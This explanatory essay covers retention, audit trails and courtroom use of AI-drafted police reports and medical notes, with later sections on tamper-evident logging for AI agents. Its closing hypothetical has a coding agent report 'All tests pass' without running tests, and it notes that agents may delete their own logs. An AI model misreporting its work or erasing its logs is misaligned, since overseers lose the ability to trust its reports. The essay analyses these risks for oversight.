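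The audit trail is more useful than EFF's criticism might suggest. It names the officer and the recordings, and includes the incident type and charge severity the officer entered. If the software blocks a draft because the officer selected "felony," and the officer tries again with "misdemeanor," a supervisor can see both attempts. The trail also keeps the full text of the acknowledgment the officer signed. But an officer can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks for that acknowledgment, and the guide does not list the model's version among the items recorded.

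### What California requires

Axon says it added the option to support new laws that require departments to keep original drafts. The main one is section 13663 of California's Penal Code, in force since January 1, 2026. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill behind it, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. The California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663* requires each law enforcement agency to have a policy on reports that AI wrote in full or in part, and sets four main duties:

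- The report must identify every AI program used, on each page or in the body of the text, and carry a prominent sentence disclosing that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage used to create the report.

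Some summaries describe stricter duties than the statute imposes. The law firm LCW told its clients in *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) that agencies must keep all drafts and that the audit trail must show who made edits. The statute does not require agencies to keep all drafts, and it defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence." The audit trail does not have to cover editing.

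A reader who has the first draft and the signed report can find every difference between them, but not who made each change. If both the officer and a sergeant worked on the text, they may give different accounts of who removed the driver's objection. An officer who dislikes the first draft may also add details, generate a second draft and edit that one. The statute's wording covers the first draft, though the report came from the second. A careful department would keep both drafts and ask its vendor which draft the software saves.

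The audit trail must identify the footage, but section 13663 does not require the agency to keep the footage as long as the report. Other retention rules may require this. If they don't, the department could be left with a first draft and the file number of a deleted video. Those records would show what the officer changed, but not whether the draft accurately described the video.

The law also covers less than its disclosure sentence suggests. It defines AI as systems that automatically draft narratives from car or body-camera recordings, or that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. This may not include a general chatbot that an officer gives one sentence and a few photographs, as the immigration agent near Chicago did, although such a draft is based on less source material than one made from footage.

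Vendors may not sell or share material a police agency gives them, except for that agency's purposes or under a court order. They may still use AI-processed data to fix faults, reduce bias and improve accuracy. Section 13663 itself sets no penalty for an agency that fails to keep a draft.

### Utah and other states

Utah acted first, but its law requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180, took effect on May 7, 2025. A report written wholly or partly with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy. Agencies must also have a policy on which AI tools employees may use and for what. SB 180 doesn't require agencies to keep drafts or an audit trail for each report.

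Utah's law is broader in that it applies to any generative AI and to both police reports and other law enforcement records, so it would cover the chatbot and the photographs. A defense lawyer who reads a disclaimer knows there was an AI draft to ask about, but in Utah the department may already have lost it.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish each tool's safeguards, such as a minimum amount of human editing or the insertion of obvious errors, and whether officers could turn them off. This would have made it easier to find departments that had disabled them. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2026), the House returned it in March and it did not become law.

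Virginia's House Bill 1294 would require more than California does. According to PolicyRisk's *VA HB1294 2027*, agencies would have to keep the first draft and an audit trail of every change. The state's attorney general could sue an agency that did not comply. These records would settle the disagreement between the officer and the sergeant if each used their own login.

*Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares AI laws in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah. California's law deals directly with the integrity of police reports, while the Texas and Colorado laws it describes cover AI much more generally. Other states have no specific rule. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026), citing an August report in Cowboy State Daily, says that Wyoming law does not require police to disclose their use of AI or keep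 the AI draft, although three of the state's police departments were testing AI report-writing tools.

Prosecutors can fill some of the gap because they decide which reports to accept. In November, Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use. A local request like this can take effect much faster than a statute, but the office can withdraw it at any time.

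### Medical records and the EU AI Act

Hospitals had to log activity in patient records long before AI scribes. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires them to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. Medicare's rules require the responsible clinician to date, time and authenticate each entry, and the hospital to keep the record for at least five years. As of 2025, federal certification criteria for health-record software also required that the software be unable to change or delete its own audit log and be able to detect whether someone had altered it.

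Medical rules also treat a correction as an addition. Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a patient can ask a hospital to amend a record, and the hospital has 60 days to respond, which it can extend once by 30 days. If it agrees, it must identify the affected entries and attach or link the amendment. If it refuses because it considers the record accurate, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must also attach or link. The original entry can stay, so a later reader can see both what another doctor relied on at the time and what turned out to be wrong. Police departments could correct signed reports the same way.

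None of these rules specifically requires a hospital to keep an ambient scribe's recording or its unsigned draft. So a hospital may be able to show who opened a note at 3:12 a.m. but not whether the scribe or the surgeon wrote "no complications."

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that provides the system and the institution that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a police report, which may matter at a trial a year or more after the event.

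Many AI systems that write records may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence but does not mention drafting reports, and the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Article 12 also does not require anyone to keep a first draft.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, from August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has moved the start to no later than December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for products. An institution should check the text in force before relying on the extra time.

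### How a log can reveal tampering

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can rewrite it unnoticed. Someone who administers a department's database can often edit the log stored there. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value. The same text always produces the same value, and even a one-letter change should produce a different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64 characters, and its designers intended that nobody could feasibly find two texts with the same value. The chain works as follows:

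1. The software writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. For each new entry, it computes a hash from the entry together with the previous entry's hash.
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the institution, such as a court clerk.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the result with the clerk's copy.

A toy function shows why the last two steps matter. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

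New hash = (7 × previous hash + number in the entry) mod 97

The first entry has no predecessor, so its "previous hash" is 0. In this example, an officer generates a draft at 22:05, changes four words and signs a minute later. Someone then alters the log to show 40 changed words, so that the review looks more careful.

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Altered number | Recomputed hash |
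|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft generated at 22:05 | 2205 | 71 | 2205 | 71 |
| 2. Words changed | 4 | 16 | 40 | 52 |
| 3. Report signed at 22:06 | 2206 | 87 | 2206 | 48 |

For the second entry, 7 × 71 + 4 = 501, which leaves a remainder of 16. If the forger changes the 4 to 40, the sum becomes 537 and the remainder 52. If the stored hash is still 16, the auditor will find the mismatch at once. If the forger also replaces 16 with 52, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because it should now be 48 and the log still has 87.

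A more careful forger would recompute that hash too. The log would then be consistent and end in 48, and only the clerk's copy, which is still 87, would reveal the change. So if a department keeps every copy of the latest hash itself, it has little protection against tampering by its own administrators.

Real systems hash the entire entry, including names and times. They also need a much stronger hash function, because in the toy version changing 4 to 101 would leave every hash the same.

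The outside copy protects only what the software logged before the copy was sent. If the department sends a hash at midnight, someone could alter a 10 p.m. entry at 11 p.m. undetected. Hourly copies would shorten that window. The department could also publish the hash, as the company Surety began doing each week in *The New York Times* in 1995. A forger would then have had to change the newspaper in every library that kept it.

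Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody changed the log after the last outside copy, not that the entries were true or the log complete. If an officer used a colleague's login, the chain preserves the wrong name. A false statement that the driver agreed to a search is still false after the report is hashed. If the software never records what an officer typed before drafting, the chain will not show that the text is missing.

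A second log from another system can expose some of these omissions. If the vendor's count shows 412 AI drafts in March and the department's log shows 397, somebody should look for the missing 15. Axon's internal tracking could serve this purpose, though the company isn't neutral when its own product is in question.

### Logging what AI agents do

The same chain can protect an agent's action log, but the log must first be stored where the agent can't change it. An agent that can run any command on a computer may be able to edit or delete a log file there, perhaps while clearing up temporary files. The surrounding software should therefore send each entry to a separate service.

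Products also describe the same action in different ways. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has been developing common names for the model an agent used, the tool it called and the amount of text it processed. Each operation has its own identifier and can include the identifier of the operation that started it. An auditor could use these identifiers to check a coordinator's claim that its subagents reviewed 240 files against the individual files each subagent opened.

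These conventions were still under development in 2025, and they came from engineers who mainly wanted to find faults and slow steps. Two practices from that work are unsuitable for official records. Engineers often keep only a sample of operations, which is enough to estimate how long a tool takes but may miss a command that deleted a folder. OpenTelemetry's conventions also leave out the content of instructions and results unless a developer turns it on, because it may be sensitive. Without that content, a log could show that the agent ran the tests but not whether they passed.

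The international standards organizations ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems that could help companies comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper in February 2026 on identifying and authorizing AI agents. The institute asked, among other things, how to make agents' logs resistant to tampering and how to connect an agent's action to the person who authorized it. Agents often act through an employee's account. If an agent without a separate identity deletes a folder, the log may show only that the employee deleted it.

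An institution that buys an agent now shouldn't wait for these standards. It can ask for full results, the model version, a separate identity for each agent and an export in a documented format. It should also test the export, since a log that only the vendor can read may be useless once the contract ends.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete drafts. A 600-word draft takes up about 4 kilobytes. If a body camera records at 2 megabits per second, video of the 17-minute traffic stop takes up about 255 megabytes, over 60,000 times as much. The first drafts for 10,000 such stops would take up about 40 megabytes, and the video about 2.6 terabytes.

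Storing video costs enough that most institutions will delete some of it. If the software uses only sound, they can keep the audio instead, which costs less. At 64 kilobits per second, a recording of the traffic stop would take up about 8 megabytes. An auditor could then check everything the software had to work from, but not whether the driver reached "toward" or "into" the glove compartment. A department should therefore keep the video whenever someone was hurt, used force or disputes what happened.

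Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping recordings. They can show the insides of people's homes and capture medical histories and bystanders' voices, and the theft of recorded consultations would do far more damage than the theft of short notes. Keeping first drafts is also risky. If a social worker deletes a false statement about suicidal thoughts, a retention rule keeps it on file, where somebody might later read it as fact. Institutions can reduce this risk by storing drafts apart from the official record, marking them clearly and logging who opens them. Axon labels its saved drafts as AI-generated and written before any human edit.

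Vendors' copies also need limits. A June 2025 Axon document on analyzing how officers edit Draft One narratives describes summarizing transcripts, filtering out personal information and keeping the summaries for up to seven years unless the customer asks for earlier deletion (Axon, 2025). Such an analysis could improve the product, but a department that kept no first drafts would know less than its vendor about how its officers edit.

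An institution can delete drafts without breaking a hash chain if it stores the drafts elsewhere and puts only their hashes in the log. After it lawfully deletes a draft, the rest of the chain can still be verified, and the log still shows that the draft existed. The software should add a long random number to each draft before hashing it and delete that number along with the draft. Otherwise someone could guess a short text, such as "no known allergies," and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

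Keeping drafts and notes may also make people less candid. Axon encourages officers to think of the details they add before drafting as an informal memo "for your eyes only." An officer who knew the department would keep this memo might leave out a doubt about which suspect had spoken, which would make the draft worse. Surgeons might likewise say less about a slip if they expected a lawyer to read every discarded sentence.

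That is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify discarding everything. A surgeon's private notes can stay private if they never enter the software. Once someone gives the software a fact, that statement is part of the source, and no one can judge the draft fairly without it. There is less reason to keep every keystroke of the later editing. Saving the first draft, any regenerated drafts and the version each person submitted would usually show who changed what, without preserving every sentence someone tried and rejected.

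Drafts are also useful when nobody disputes a record. The Davis researchers could measure how often physicians left notes unedited only because the vendor had data on the edits. A police department that keeps first drafts could measure how often its officers leave reports unedited. When it discovers that a model has been inventing consent to searches, it could also look for other reports with the same sentence.

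For most records, a sensible minimum is to keep the first draft, the submitted versions and the audit trail for as long as the official record. The recording should be kept at least until the deadline for a complaint or an appeal, if privacy law allows. A hospital that can't keep every recording that long could keep all its audio for a few weeks, then keep only a random sample for audits and any recording connected with a complication or a complaint.

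## Using an AI-written record in court

Most police reports affect a case without becoming trial evidence, often because the defendant pleads guilty. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the first law review article on the subject, Ferguson (2025) expects AI drafts to matter most for misdemeanors and minor felonies. The rules of evidence offer little protection in such cases because the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have largely copied, mostly do not apply to arrest warrants, bail, preliminary hearings or sentencing.

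Ferguson contrasts a narrow view of police reports, that they supply facts to the lawyers, with a broader one, that they also make officers account for how they used their power. An AI draft could serve the first purpose well but the second badly, because the model may supply a justification for a search that is common in reports but that the officer never had. Ferguson also argues, according to Jotwell, that the tedium of paperwork discourages some arrests, so removing it could lead to more of them. That is plausible, but the Manchester trial found little or no time savings, which suggests that the paperwork has not gone away.

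### Two rulings in Arizona

In November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, made two pretrial rulings in cases with AI-drafted reports. In each, he had to decide whether there was *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the accused had committed the crime.

In the first case, a state trooper arrested a driver for drunk driving. The trooper reported a speed of about 100 miles an hour, a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. According to Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, the statement ended with a disclosure that a product called Truleo AI had helped to generate it, and that all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account." Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI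 had written the allegations, so he could not find probable cause and released the driver. The prosecution could still go ahead, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), but the driver missed his next court date.

The second case involved a domestic disturbance and a report written with Draft One. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, felony assault, because by the officer's account the suspect had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the alleged victim. The use of AI had little to do with that finding. Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanors, but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew so little about what the AI had contributed.

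These rulings don't bind other courts, and the first is open to criticism because courts routinely accept an officer's signed statement without asking who typed it, and this statement attributed every fact to the trooper. But Fenzel had no way to tell which sentences described things the trooper remembered. The state police told ABC News that troopers must check a draft against body-camera footage and that a supervisor must review it, but the disclosure mentioned neither step.

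Prosecutors in the county have offered police a standard disclosure. In a November 10 email, which Grigg obtained, they admitted that they did not know what judges wanted. According to The Phoenix Focal, the proposed text describes AI as "solely an administrative writing aid" and states, in substance, that it helped with grammar, organization and clarity, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. This is close to the assurance that had just failed in the drunk-driving case. It would also be misleading in many Draft One reports, where the software writes the narrative. A more useful disclosure would give specifics, such as: "Draft One wrote this from 17 minutes of body-camera audio. I added the reason for the search and checked the driver's answer about consent against the video."

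Other prosecutors have been more cautious. According to EFF, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told officers not to use the technology for now because they feared it would compromise cases. Jones reported that in September 2026 the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, warned police to "be cautious." Prosecutors who refuse AI-drafted reports can stop the practice locally, but they also lose any benefit from the drafts. If they instead required the recording and the first draft, they could keep that benefit and check the text.

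### The police report at trial

Suppose the search in the hypothetical traffic stop turned up an illegal pistol and the driver is now on trial. The signed report contains the false sentence "He agreed to a search of the car."

The dispute over consent would normally come first, at a hearing where the driver asks the judge to exclude the pistol. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that judges deciding preliminary questions like this are not ordinarily bound by the rules on admissibility. The judge could therefore consider the report even if a jury could never see it. The driver's best way to challenge the report would be with the recording, if the department still has it.

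At trial, the prosecutor would first have to *authenticate* the report, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the prosecutor claims it is. This is easy because the officer can testify, "That is the report I signed." A first draft written by software makes no difference, because authentication does not establish that anything in the report is true.

The next obstacle is *hearsay*, a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. If the prosecutor offers the report to prove that the driver reached toward the glove compartment, the report is hearsay. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the jury cannot watch the person make the statement under oath and answer questions about it. The rule has many exceptions, and a report that quotes other people needs one for the report itself and one for each quoted statement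 that is also hearsay. The driver's own words are usually admissible against him because the rules do not treat a party's statement as hearsay when the other side offers it. A passenger's words would need a separate exception.

Two exceptions might apply to a report. The *business-records* exception covers records that an organization makes regularly, at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge. The *public-records* exception covers what officials observe under a legal duty to report, but in a criminal case it does not cover what law enforcement personnel observed. In *United States v. Oates* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to let prosecutors avoid that limit by calling an official report a business record. Courts sometimes admit routine entries, such as the license plates of cars crossing a border, but an account of a disputed search is not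 routine.

So the officer has to testify. If he has forgotten a detail, the prosecutor may *refresh his memory* by showing him the report. Almost any document can be used for this, even an inaccurate one or one written by someone else, because the evidence is supposed to be his revived memory, not the document. The defense may inspect the document and question him about it. The assumption that he is recalling the event is less reliable than usual with an AI draft, because a false sentence in the draft may have created the memory.

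If reading the report does not help the officer remember, the prosecutor can try *recorded recollection*. The report may then be read to the jury if the officer once knew the facts, can no longer recall them well enough to testify fully, made or adopted the record while they were fresh in his memory, and can show that it accurately reflects what he knew. An AI draft may qualify because the officer can adopt a record he did not write, but only for facts he knew himself. If the Oklahoma City sergeant never heard the color of the suspects' car, that detail would not qualify even if he signed the report.

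The limit on police observations applies only in criminal cases, so in a crash lawsuit the report can be admitted as a public record unless the opposing party shows that it is untrustworthy. A driver who lost because of one wrong sentence would have to show that the software mistranscribed or fabricated it, which may be impossible if the department has kept only the signed text.

### The operative note in a malpractice suit

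An operative note is easier to use in court. Suppose a surgeon nicks the bowel and repairs it. The AI draft omits both events and includes the words "no complications," and the surgeon signs it. The patient then develops a leak and sues.

Either side might want to use the note. If the patient offers it against the surgeon, it is not hearsay, because it counts as an opposing party's statement. That rule includes statements that a party has shown they adopted or believed to be true, and a signature is good evidence of that. The surgeon could explain that software wrote the sentence, but that would amount to admitting they signed a medical record without reading it properly.

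If the surgeon offers the note to prove that nothing went wrong, it has to qualify as a business record. Hospitals make such notes routinely, and the business-records exception expressly covers opinions and diagnoses as well as events. The exception also requires that the information come from "someone with knowledge". A surgeon's dictation meets that requirement, but when software generates a note from video, no such person vouches for it until the surgeon reviews it. The argument for admitting the note therefore depends on how thoroughly the surgeon actually checked it.

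The patient can still defeat the exception by showing that the source of the information, or the way the hospital prepared the note, makes it untrustworthy. An audit trail showing that the surgeon signed a two-page draft nine seconds after opening it would help, as would evidence that the product inserts "no complications" by default. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court kept out a railroad's accident report because the railroad had prepared it mainly for litigation. The patient might raise a similar objection if the surgeon reworded the draft because of a possible lawsuit, though most operative notes have an obvious medical purpose.

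The exception was designed for records written by people, and it requires the opponent to show that a record is untrustworthy. That burden is reasonable when the opponent can question the writer, but it is heavier when the mistake may be in a vendor's prompt that neither the patient nor the surgeon has seen.

### Whose statement it is

On the simplest view, the text is the statement of whoever signs it. Lawyers write most affidavits, but courts treat each one as the statement of the witness who swears to it. This view also makes a person who can explain the text responsible for it, and it prevents an officer caught in a lie from blaming the software for misunderstanding a chaotic video, an excuse that worries EFF.

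Signing a statement does not give the signer knowledge of what it describes. A lawyer drafting an affidavit asks the witness what happened and writes down the answers. Drafting software often works from a recording instead, so the signer may see some of the claims for the first time in the draft. Witnesses may generally testify only about things they know personally, so an officer who signs a draft can adopt its account of what the officer perceived, but not of what only the microphone caught.

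The rival view is that some of the text is a machine's output. American courts have generally held that such output is not hearsay, because the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), laboratory machines had measured alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood. The court held that the readings came from the machines rather than the technicians who ran the tests, so the driver had no right to cross-examine the technicians. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), another court decided that a pin Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay. It added that a pin placed and labeled by hand would have been hearsay.

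An AI draft falls between a human statement and machine output, because people supplied the information but no person chose the wording. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That leaves a gap, since courts would ordinarily have reason to exclude a statement when there is nobody to question about it.

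In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment partly fills this gap by giving defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors cannot use an absent witness's *testimonial* statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to establish facts for a prosecution. Most arrest reports are close to the standard example of a testimonial statement.

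In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this to a laboratory report on a driver's blood alcohol, holding that another analyst from the same laboratory could not testify in place of the one who had signed it. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) summarizes the case as requiring the technician behind the report to attend the trial. By the same reasoning, if the officer who signed an AI-drafted report has moved away, neither his sergeant nor an engineer from Axon can present it for him.

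In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected one way around that rule. The analyst who had tested suspected drugs did not testify, so another expert used the analyst's notes and report to give his own opinion on what the substances were. The state argued that the notes only explained his opinion. The Court disagreed because the notes supported the opinion only if they were true, which meant the prosecution was using them for their truth. It sent the case back for the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial. Lower courts have since split over whether an expert may rely on such a report without disclosing it to the jury, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that most of those courts forbid it.

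Suppose a crash expert estimates a car's speed from an absent officer's report, which software drafted from the officer's spoken description of the skid marks. If the officer signed the report, *Smith* should apply just as it would to a typed one. If nobody signed it, courts should be wary if a prosecutor argues that the text came from a machine rather than a witness. The report still describes what the officer claimed to see, even though software reworded it. If courts accepted the prosecutor's argument, a police department could avoid the Confrontation Clause for its officers' statements by running them through a language model.

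The right to confront a witness may not help the defense much even when the officer testifies. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a beating had left the victim with severe memory loss, and the Supreme Court held that the chance to question him satisfied the right, although he could not remember seeing his attacker. An officer could similarly answer, "I don't remember the driver's words, but I reviewed the report before I signed it." The defense can then ask how long the review took, whether he watched the footage and what the first draft contained, but these questions are useful only if someone kept records that could contradict a false answer.

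### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has been considering a new rule for machine output that reaches a jury without an expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony, which are in Rule 702, to the machine. In its current draft, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in May 2026, the rule would apply when three things are true: the evidence is a product of artificial intelligence, no expert witness presents it, and Rule 702 would govern the same content if a person testified to it. The party offering the evidence would then have to establish that it:

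1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Using an AI-written record in court would ordinarily require an expert who could explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

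Proposed Rule 707 is aimed at what the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* calls "expert-like conclusions," such as an AI system's conclusion, based on a patient's symptoms, that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Most statements in a signed police report are not conclusions of this kind. If an officer testified that a driver handed over his license, that would be ordinary testimony about something the officer saw, and Rule 702 would not apply. Rule 707 would therefore not apply to the same sentence in an AI-drafted report, even if the software had made it up.

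Some sentences in a report could come under the rule because they state conclusions an expert would normally give. Examples are an AI estimate of a car's speed from the length of its skid marks and a computer-vision finding that a surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety in a gallbladder operation. If the surgeon signs the note and then testifies as a qualified expert, Rule 702 would govern that opinion directly. The gap in coverage is largest for plain factual claims, which are also the claims that drafting software most often has to get right.

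The draft also may not cover AI-written reports, because its definition refers to systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions." A lawyer could argue that a language model is included because it predicts words, but a narrative of an arrest is not a prediction in the everyday sense. The committee's separate draft on *deepfakes*, fabricated material passed off as real, does mention generated text. It would require someone challenging an item to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. That would not help someone challenging a report openly labeled as AI-drafted, since the report is what it purports to be.

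The committee's proposed commentary would still help lawyers challenge a draft. In it, the committee tells judges to look at what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A product that deletes its first drafts would do poorly on all three.

The rule is not close to taking effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing an earlier version, which covered "machine-generated evidence" and exempted simple scientific instruments. Of the 59 written comments the public sent by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Defense lawyers did not all support it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) urged the committee to pause, while the ACLU argued that prosecutors were already presenting AI evidence without experts. Critics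 feared that the rule would encourage prosecutors to do this. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposed rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either draft was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, courts have to apply existing rules, which were written for people and simpler machines, to AI-written records.

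### First drafts and the defense

California has settled part of the authorship question. Under section 13663 of its Penal Code, a draft made with AI "shall not constitute an officer's statement." Only the official report, which the officer signs, counts as one.

The effect is clearest when an officer contradicts a draft. Suppose the first draft about the traffic stop says the driver agreed to the search, and the officer corrects it before signing. At trial he testifies that the driver objected. If the draft counted as his own earlier statement, a lawyer could present it as a *prior inconsistent statement*, and in California the jury could treat it as evidence that the driver agreed. The clause rightly prevents this, because the officer never made the claim. Without it, officers would have a reason to leave errors in a draft to avoid appearing to have changed their story.

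The signed report gets no such protection. Lawyers have always been able to use one to attack an officer's credibility. In federal court, though, a witness's earlier inconsistent statement has generally counted as proof of the facts only if the witness made it under oath at a hearing, trial or deposition. An amendment to Rule 801, due to take effect on December 1, 2026 unless Congress intervened, removes that condition. If an officer signs a report without noticing that the software invented a driver's agreement, and later testifies truthfully that the driver objected, the jury could then treat the report as evidence that the driver agreed.

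California's clause does not make first drafts secret or inadmissible. A defense lawyer could offer one to show what the software produced and what the officer changed, rather than to prove what happened at the stop. The clause may matter more for *discovery*, the process by which each side obtains the other's evidence. Discovery laws commonly require prosecutors to hand over their witnesses' statements, and a prosecutor could argue that this duty does not cover a document that is not the officer's statement.

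The Constitution limits this argument. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favorable to the defendant and material to the outcome. Later cases extended this duty to evidence that undermines a witness and to evidence that only the police hold. If the first draft correctly recorded "I'd rather you didn't," and the officer changed it to "He agreed," the draft is favorable evidence regardless of who counts as its author, and no state statute can override the duty to disclose it.

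Routinely disclosing the AI's draft to the defense would be simpler and fairer than deciding case by case. Prosecutors cannot tell whether a draft is harmless without reading it, and an overworked prosecutor may not recognize which change matters to the defense. The decision is harder in ordinary cases, where a draft may contain a dozen small errors that the officer properly corrected. Prosecutors can reasonably object that disclosing every draft invites cross-examination about mistakes the officer never made, but the judge would be free to stop questions about trivial corrections.

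A defendant has a weaker claim if the draft no longer exists. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the defendant violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A department could deny bad faith by saying that its software deleted every draft automatically. The defense might point to Axon's wish to avoid "disclosure headaches," though a vendor's motive does not prove bad faith by the police.

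### The presumption in England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In 1984, Parliament required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to prove that the computer had worked properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found that requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments work correctly then applied to computers.

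The Post Office Horizon case showed the harm this could do. Horizon was an accounting system, built by the company now called Fujitsu, that the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Over about 15 years it prosecuted more than 700 people, commonly for theft or false accounting, and some went to prison.

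A subpostmaster who suspected a fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, needed evidence of it to overcome the legal presumption that the computer was working properly. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, and the subpostmaster usually had only the figures on the screen. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more data before her trial in 2010, but the trial went ahead, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

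The presumption was one of several causes. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew, and many defendants had pleaded guilty under pressure. But the presumption made those failures easier, because the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked until someone without access to the system gave a reason to doubt it.

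In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still in force that year. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as a photograph or a text message. Bringing back the 1984 requirement would add work to cases in which nobody doubts the computer. Some lawyers and computer scientists have proposed a middle course, in which whoever relies on a system must first disclose its known faults and the records of how they were managed.

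The presumption that a computer was working correctly is poorly suited to AI-drafted reports. The Post Office's Horizon system was malfunctioning when it showed shortfalls that did not exist, but a language model that writes "He agreed to a search" from an unclear transcript may be running exactly as its makers built it. Proof that the computer was working correctly would therefore barely help a court decide whether the sentence is true.

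A more useful English rule is section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. When a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the output is admissible in a criminal case only if someone proves that the information was accurate. This would plainly cover a report generated from an officer's dictation. But the rule requires proof only that the input was accurate, so a court would still need the source and the draft to find out whether the software had changed the information.

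### An AI agent's log as evidence

Suppose a company's coding agent changes an online store's payment system and reports "All tests pass" without running any tests. The change corrupts the store's orders, and the store sues. The table shows how the federal rules would probably treat the records the agent left.

| Record | Likely treatment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action log captured by the software | Not hearsay; a qualified person can authenticate it with a written certificate | May omit results, or show only the employee whose account the agent used |
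| Agent's final report | Probably not hearsay, because no person made the statement | Nobody can cross-examine the agent |
| Engineer's message approving the report | The store can use it against the company as an employee's statement | The engineer may not have checked anything |
| Second model's account of what caused the failure | Rule 707 would apply if the company offered it without an expert | Needs proof that the model's method is reliable |

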